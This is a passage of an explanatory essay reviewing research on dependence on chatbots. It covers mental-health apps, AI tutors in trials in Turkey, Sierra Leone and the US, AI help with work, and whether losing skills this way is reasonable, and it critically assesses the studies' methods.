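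Access to Mindsurf raised the chance that a woman had seen a psychotherapist in the past month by 35%, with the increase concentrated among the more distressed. This randomised result counts against the worry raised by the finding that a single conversation with GPT-4 Turbo made people less set on seeing only a human therapist. It doesn't show that an app works better when a therapist is available. Dunn's suggestion about isolated people implies the opposite, though both ideas may be right. People with nobody else to talk to have the most to gain from a chat, but they also have the fewest ways to avoid becoming dependent on the chatbot.

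**Motive.** The women in the Mindsurf trial had answered an advertisement about emotional well-being, and the students had signed up for course credit. Very few people in these trials were seeking a friend or an escape. Suh and colleagues found that those motives were associated with more problematic use a year later. Researchers can't randomly assign motives, but they could recruit people who have just downloaded a companion app and randomly offer half of them something like Flourish instead.

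**Payment.** In all of these trials, the researchers paid for the chatbot or chose a free version, and in most they also paid participants or gave them credit for taking part. None of the trials shows what a chatbot does when its maker earns more the longer people stay. Angelucci and colleagues argue that relying on subscription income is an obstacle for apps like Mindsurf, because that income depends on months of use while most of the benefit comes in the first few weeks. A company in that position has a reason to add the retention tactics found in companion apps, or to make its lessons slightly less complete.

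Flourish belongs to a public benefit company but still has badges, a streak counter and optional daily notifications. These may be harmless when the habit they build is calling a friend, but nobody has compared the app with and without them. Changing who pays would help, because a university that bought an app for all its students at a fixed price would lose nothing when a student no longer needed it.

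## Help with study and work that weakens skill

The women who used Mindsurf kept some of their new habits after they stopped opening the app. Carol may instead be losing skill at writing supplier emails, which ChatGPT writes well for her every time. If it went down for a week, she might find them harder to write than she did before January. That would be dependence without any bond with the chatbot, and it can develop even when the help is good each time.

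The usual explanation has four steps:

1. *Less effort.* Carol pastes in a supplier's complaint and gets a finished reply.
2. *Less practice.* She writes few difficult emails herself, so she stops improving and may get worse.
3. *Less confidence.* When she does write one, it takes longer than she now expects, and she doubts the result.
4. *Earlier recourse.* Next time she opens the chatbot before trying, and the cycle starts again.

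Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest two reasons why people might become less willing to work alone. People used to getting answers in seconds may come to feel that ten minutes is too long to spend on a problem, and if they never struggle through one, they don't find out what they are capable of.

### Testing people without the AI

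Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested maths students at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but held back the answer, and some without AI. Everyone then took a test alone. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results:

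| Practised with | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 127% more | No difference |

A 17% drop would take a class average of 60 down to about 50. Students who used the hint-giving version avoided this drop. They solved more than twice as many practice problems as students without AI, but did no better on the test. Marks for work done with AI are therefore a poor guide to what a student has learned.

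Students with AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This apparent overconfidence doesn't fit the third step very well. Perhaps people overrate themselves while they have the chatbot and lose confidence when they have to manage without it, but four sessions are too few to show that.

The groups were also less comparable than a simple lottery would have made them. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), a reanalysis, reports that the school assigned students to classrooms at random, but the researchers assigned classrooms to groups with a program that matched their characteristics. Only 13 of the 44 classrooms analysed had the ordinary chatbot, and six of those had a teacher with no class in another group. If a few of those teachers were weaker than average, the chatbot would look worse than it was.

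Grace Liu and Christian's team ran three shorter experiments with American adults. In the first two, people solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3, and in the third they answered reading comprehension questions. Half of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments it was given the solutions in advance, so people could get them by typing "answer?". After about 10 minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers counted skips as giving up.

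| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Difference in standard deviations | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by asking GPT-5. This removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the group with it, so the comparison was between the more skilled members of the first group and nearly everyone in the second. Grace Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and used a test before the practice in the second version, where the gap fell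 from 17 points to 6.

The evidence on giving up is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. One of the three results has this flaw, another could be chance (p = 0.24), and the third comes from about 80 people per group. Participants also earned nothing extra for solving a problem, so they may have skipped problems only because they saw no reason to bother once the easy method was gone.

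It's also unlikely that anyone lost the ability to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. The people without AI had just worked through eleven or twelve problems and seen the solution whenever they got one wrong, while most of the AI users had been copying answers and missed some of that practice. Years of missed practice, though, could have much the same result as losing the skill.

How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems, and the 27% who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But the few who had the chatbot and didn't use it solved 89%. A chatbot they didn't use can't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably keener or more able to begin with, and the people who asked for hints may have been too.

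Shen and Tamkin's 2026 study for Anthropic of programmers learning a new tool suggests the same thing, though Grace Liu and colleagues class it among the studies with small samples. None of the experiments described here tests the fourth step. Researchers could test it by giving people the chatbot back after the test and measuring how long they try a problem before asking for help.

One trial suggests that early help from AI is not harmful in itself. Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students prepare for an exam that rewarded good results. Students with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only a textbook. Among the students with the tutor, those who had to read on their own first scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than those who could use it from the start. The reward may explain why these results differ from those of the fraction experiments, since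 people who know they will need the knowledge have a reason to use a tutor to acquire it.

### Two tutors with opposite results

On average, AI has helped students in trials. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) pooled 14 studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). The paper's own experiment also found a gain, which faded. Students with AI access in that experiment were more likely to break the rules on the first test. An earlier review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found clear gains while students had the AI and mixed results when they worked without it.

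Two trials from 2026 had opposite results. In June, Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks with its Gemini tutor had raised maths scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations, with stronger students gaining most. In October, Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues reported a trial with 2,379 students at the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The university gave 15 of 30 instructors an AI assistant for their courses (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant.

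| | Sierra Leone | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maths | Many, from English to biology |
| Length | Eight weeks | One semester |
| Who directed the use | Teachers | Students, if they chose to use it |
| Outcome | A test without AI | Final course grades |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | −0.37 |

Any of these differences could help explain the gap. A teacher can make a class try a problem before anyone asks the tutor, whereas a student with a deadline may just want the answer. About 74% of the Maryland students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. Students in Sierra Leone may also have had less help already, so a tutor would add more there than at a large American university, where students can turn to lecturers, classmates and ordinary ChatGPT. But each trial compared a whole package with normal teaching,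 so neither can show which difference mattered.

Bartanen (2026) identifies a further problem with the Maryland result in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*. Only about 15% of the students who had the assistant ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If uptake was similar in the sections behind the headline figure, and the assistant affected only the students who used it, their grades would have to fall by 0.37 / 0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations. That would take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, a drop too large for a few one-off questions to cause.

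So if the drop is real, most of it came about in some other way. Perhaps an official assistant made students feel freer to use ChatGPT for coursework, or instructors changed how they taught. Participation on the course website, which includes handing in assignments and taking quizzes, fell by 0.90 standard deviations, so something seems to have differed between the classes. The drop could also be due to chance. With so few instructors, a few strict markers could move the average, and across all courses the effect was smaller (−0.29) and missed the usual threshold for significance. The trial is a good reason to test such tools before giving them to 40,000 students, as the university did, but it's weak evidence that using one makes people less able.

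The assistant gave direct answers by default, and at the end of the term only two instructors had it set to guide students towards the answer, so the study also didn't test tutoring in the usual sense.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite result in higher education, so the gap can't be explained only by the difference between schools and universities. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, mostly in applied maths and data subjects, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got them first. On supervised exams without AI, students in those classes scored 0.32 standard deviations higher (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer.

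That fits the idea that effort is what matters, but the tools ranged from role-play to exam practice, and the trial was too small to compare them. The researchers also left out results from ten classes because students could have used AI in the exams, a sensible decision but one they hadn't planned in advance.

AI tutors that hold back answers don't necessarily improve learning much. In *One Click Away*, a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, a tutor configured to coach students raised maths scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that a tutor's value depends on exercises that help students learn from their mistakes.

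A trial planned for 2027 in England should isolate one of these differences. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*, Year 10 pupils will revise science with a chatbot in its guided mode, with the same kind of chatbot in its standard mode, or without AI. They will take a test alone one to two weeks later.

### What young adults say about depending on AI

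In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 to describe dependence in their own words in an online questionnaire. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent themselves.

Many of them described the four steps without prompting. One passed a maths class by relying completely on AI. A programmer who now mostly reviews chatbot-written code had noticed their coding skills "begin to atrophy". Another respondent knew they could learn without a chatbot, but found a new problem "much more intimidating" without one. Someone else wondered whether they had fewer skills than they thought and only "false security" from using AI. The Turkish students' overconfidence might eventually turn into similar doubt.

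These are impressions. Milton and colleagues didn't test anyone's skills, so a programmer who feels rusty may be as good as ever. They also recruited partly through a newsletter for Microsoft interns, who may use AI more than most people their age.

People who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but session length didn't clearly distinguish the two groups. This is another reason to doubt that a reminder after three hours would help. The dependent group also tended to disagree with statements on existing dependence questionnaires, such as being unable to bear losing access. Those statements suit someone attached to a companion better than someone who can't start an essay alone. The separate instrumental scale in LLM-D12 is meant to cover the second kind of dependence.

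Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, but several answers across the group described both practical and emotional reliance. One person used a chatbot to double-check things, which is practical, and to reassure themselves, which is a way of managing a feeling. Another needed to consult a chatbot before making a decision and also felt they had to talk to one to feel better when anxious. For someone like that, the same habit serves both needs. If Carol no longer trusts her judgement about what to write to a supplier, she may not trust it about what to write to her sister either, and in both cases the chatbot relieves the doubt.

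This is a more specific version of the drift from practical to emotional use, in which lost confidence links the two. The answers show that one person can rely on a chatbot in both ways, but not that one kind of reliance led to the other. The dependent group also reported using a chatbot somewhat more because it validated their thoughts and feelings, so approval may lead people who came for help with work to use it more.

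### When giving up a skill is reasonable

Most people can't do long division quickly any more, and few are worse off for it. A calculator is cheap, always there and practically never wrong, so they spent the hours they would have practised on something else. Someone could say the same about Carol's emails. If ChatGPT writes them better than she does and she would rather spend the time on the accounts, it is reasonable for her to let the skill fade. She would be dependent by the definition used here, but people accept this kind of dependence all the time, on calculators, cars and accountants.

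This is a good argument, and it gets better as chatbots make fewer mistakes. It fails in at least four situations.

*The user can't tell when the tool is wrong.* Bastani and colleagues stress that generative AI is fallible and that users have to check its output. Carol can safely stop composing emails as long as she still knows the contract well enough to notice that the draft offers 60 days instead of 30. But checking is also a skill, and she may lose it if the drafts are right for months.

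*Other skills can depend on the one a person gives up.* Grace Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which a calculator can handle but which children must understand before they can learn algebra. An accountant with twenty years' experience who stops drafting emails keeps most of what writing them taught her, but a trainee who has never drafted one hasn't learned it. Both may miss the difference until something unusual comes up.

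*Access isn't secure.* Some people lost their working routines when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. Employers can block a chatbot's site, and exams usually don't allow chatbots. Carol could reduce this risk by making sure she can work with more than one chatbot, so that losing one matters much less.

*Doing it oneself is part of the point.* Carol's sister might care a great deal who wrote the apology, whereas a supplier doesn't care who wrote an email. One of the young adults, who knew someone they considered dependent, hated it when people used AI to talk to them and wanted "an actual human response". Carol also has to think about her sister's morning to work out what to apologise for, and even a perfect draft won't do that thinking for her.

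The argument also assumes that people decide to give up a skill, as someone might decide to stop doing their own tax return. But one of the young adults turned to chatbots too quickly, despite knowing that doing the work themselves would probably be good for them. If people regret giving up a skill even as they do it, it is not much of a defence that a wiser person might have chosen to.
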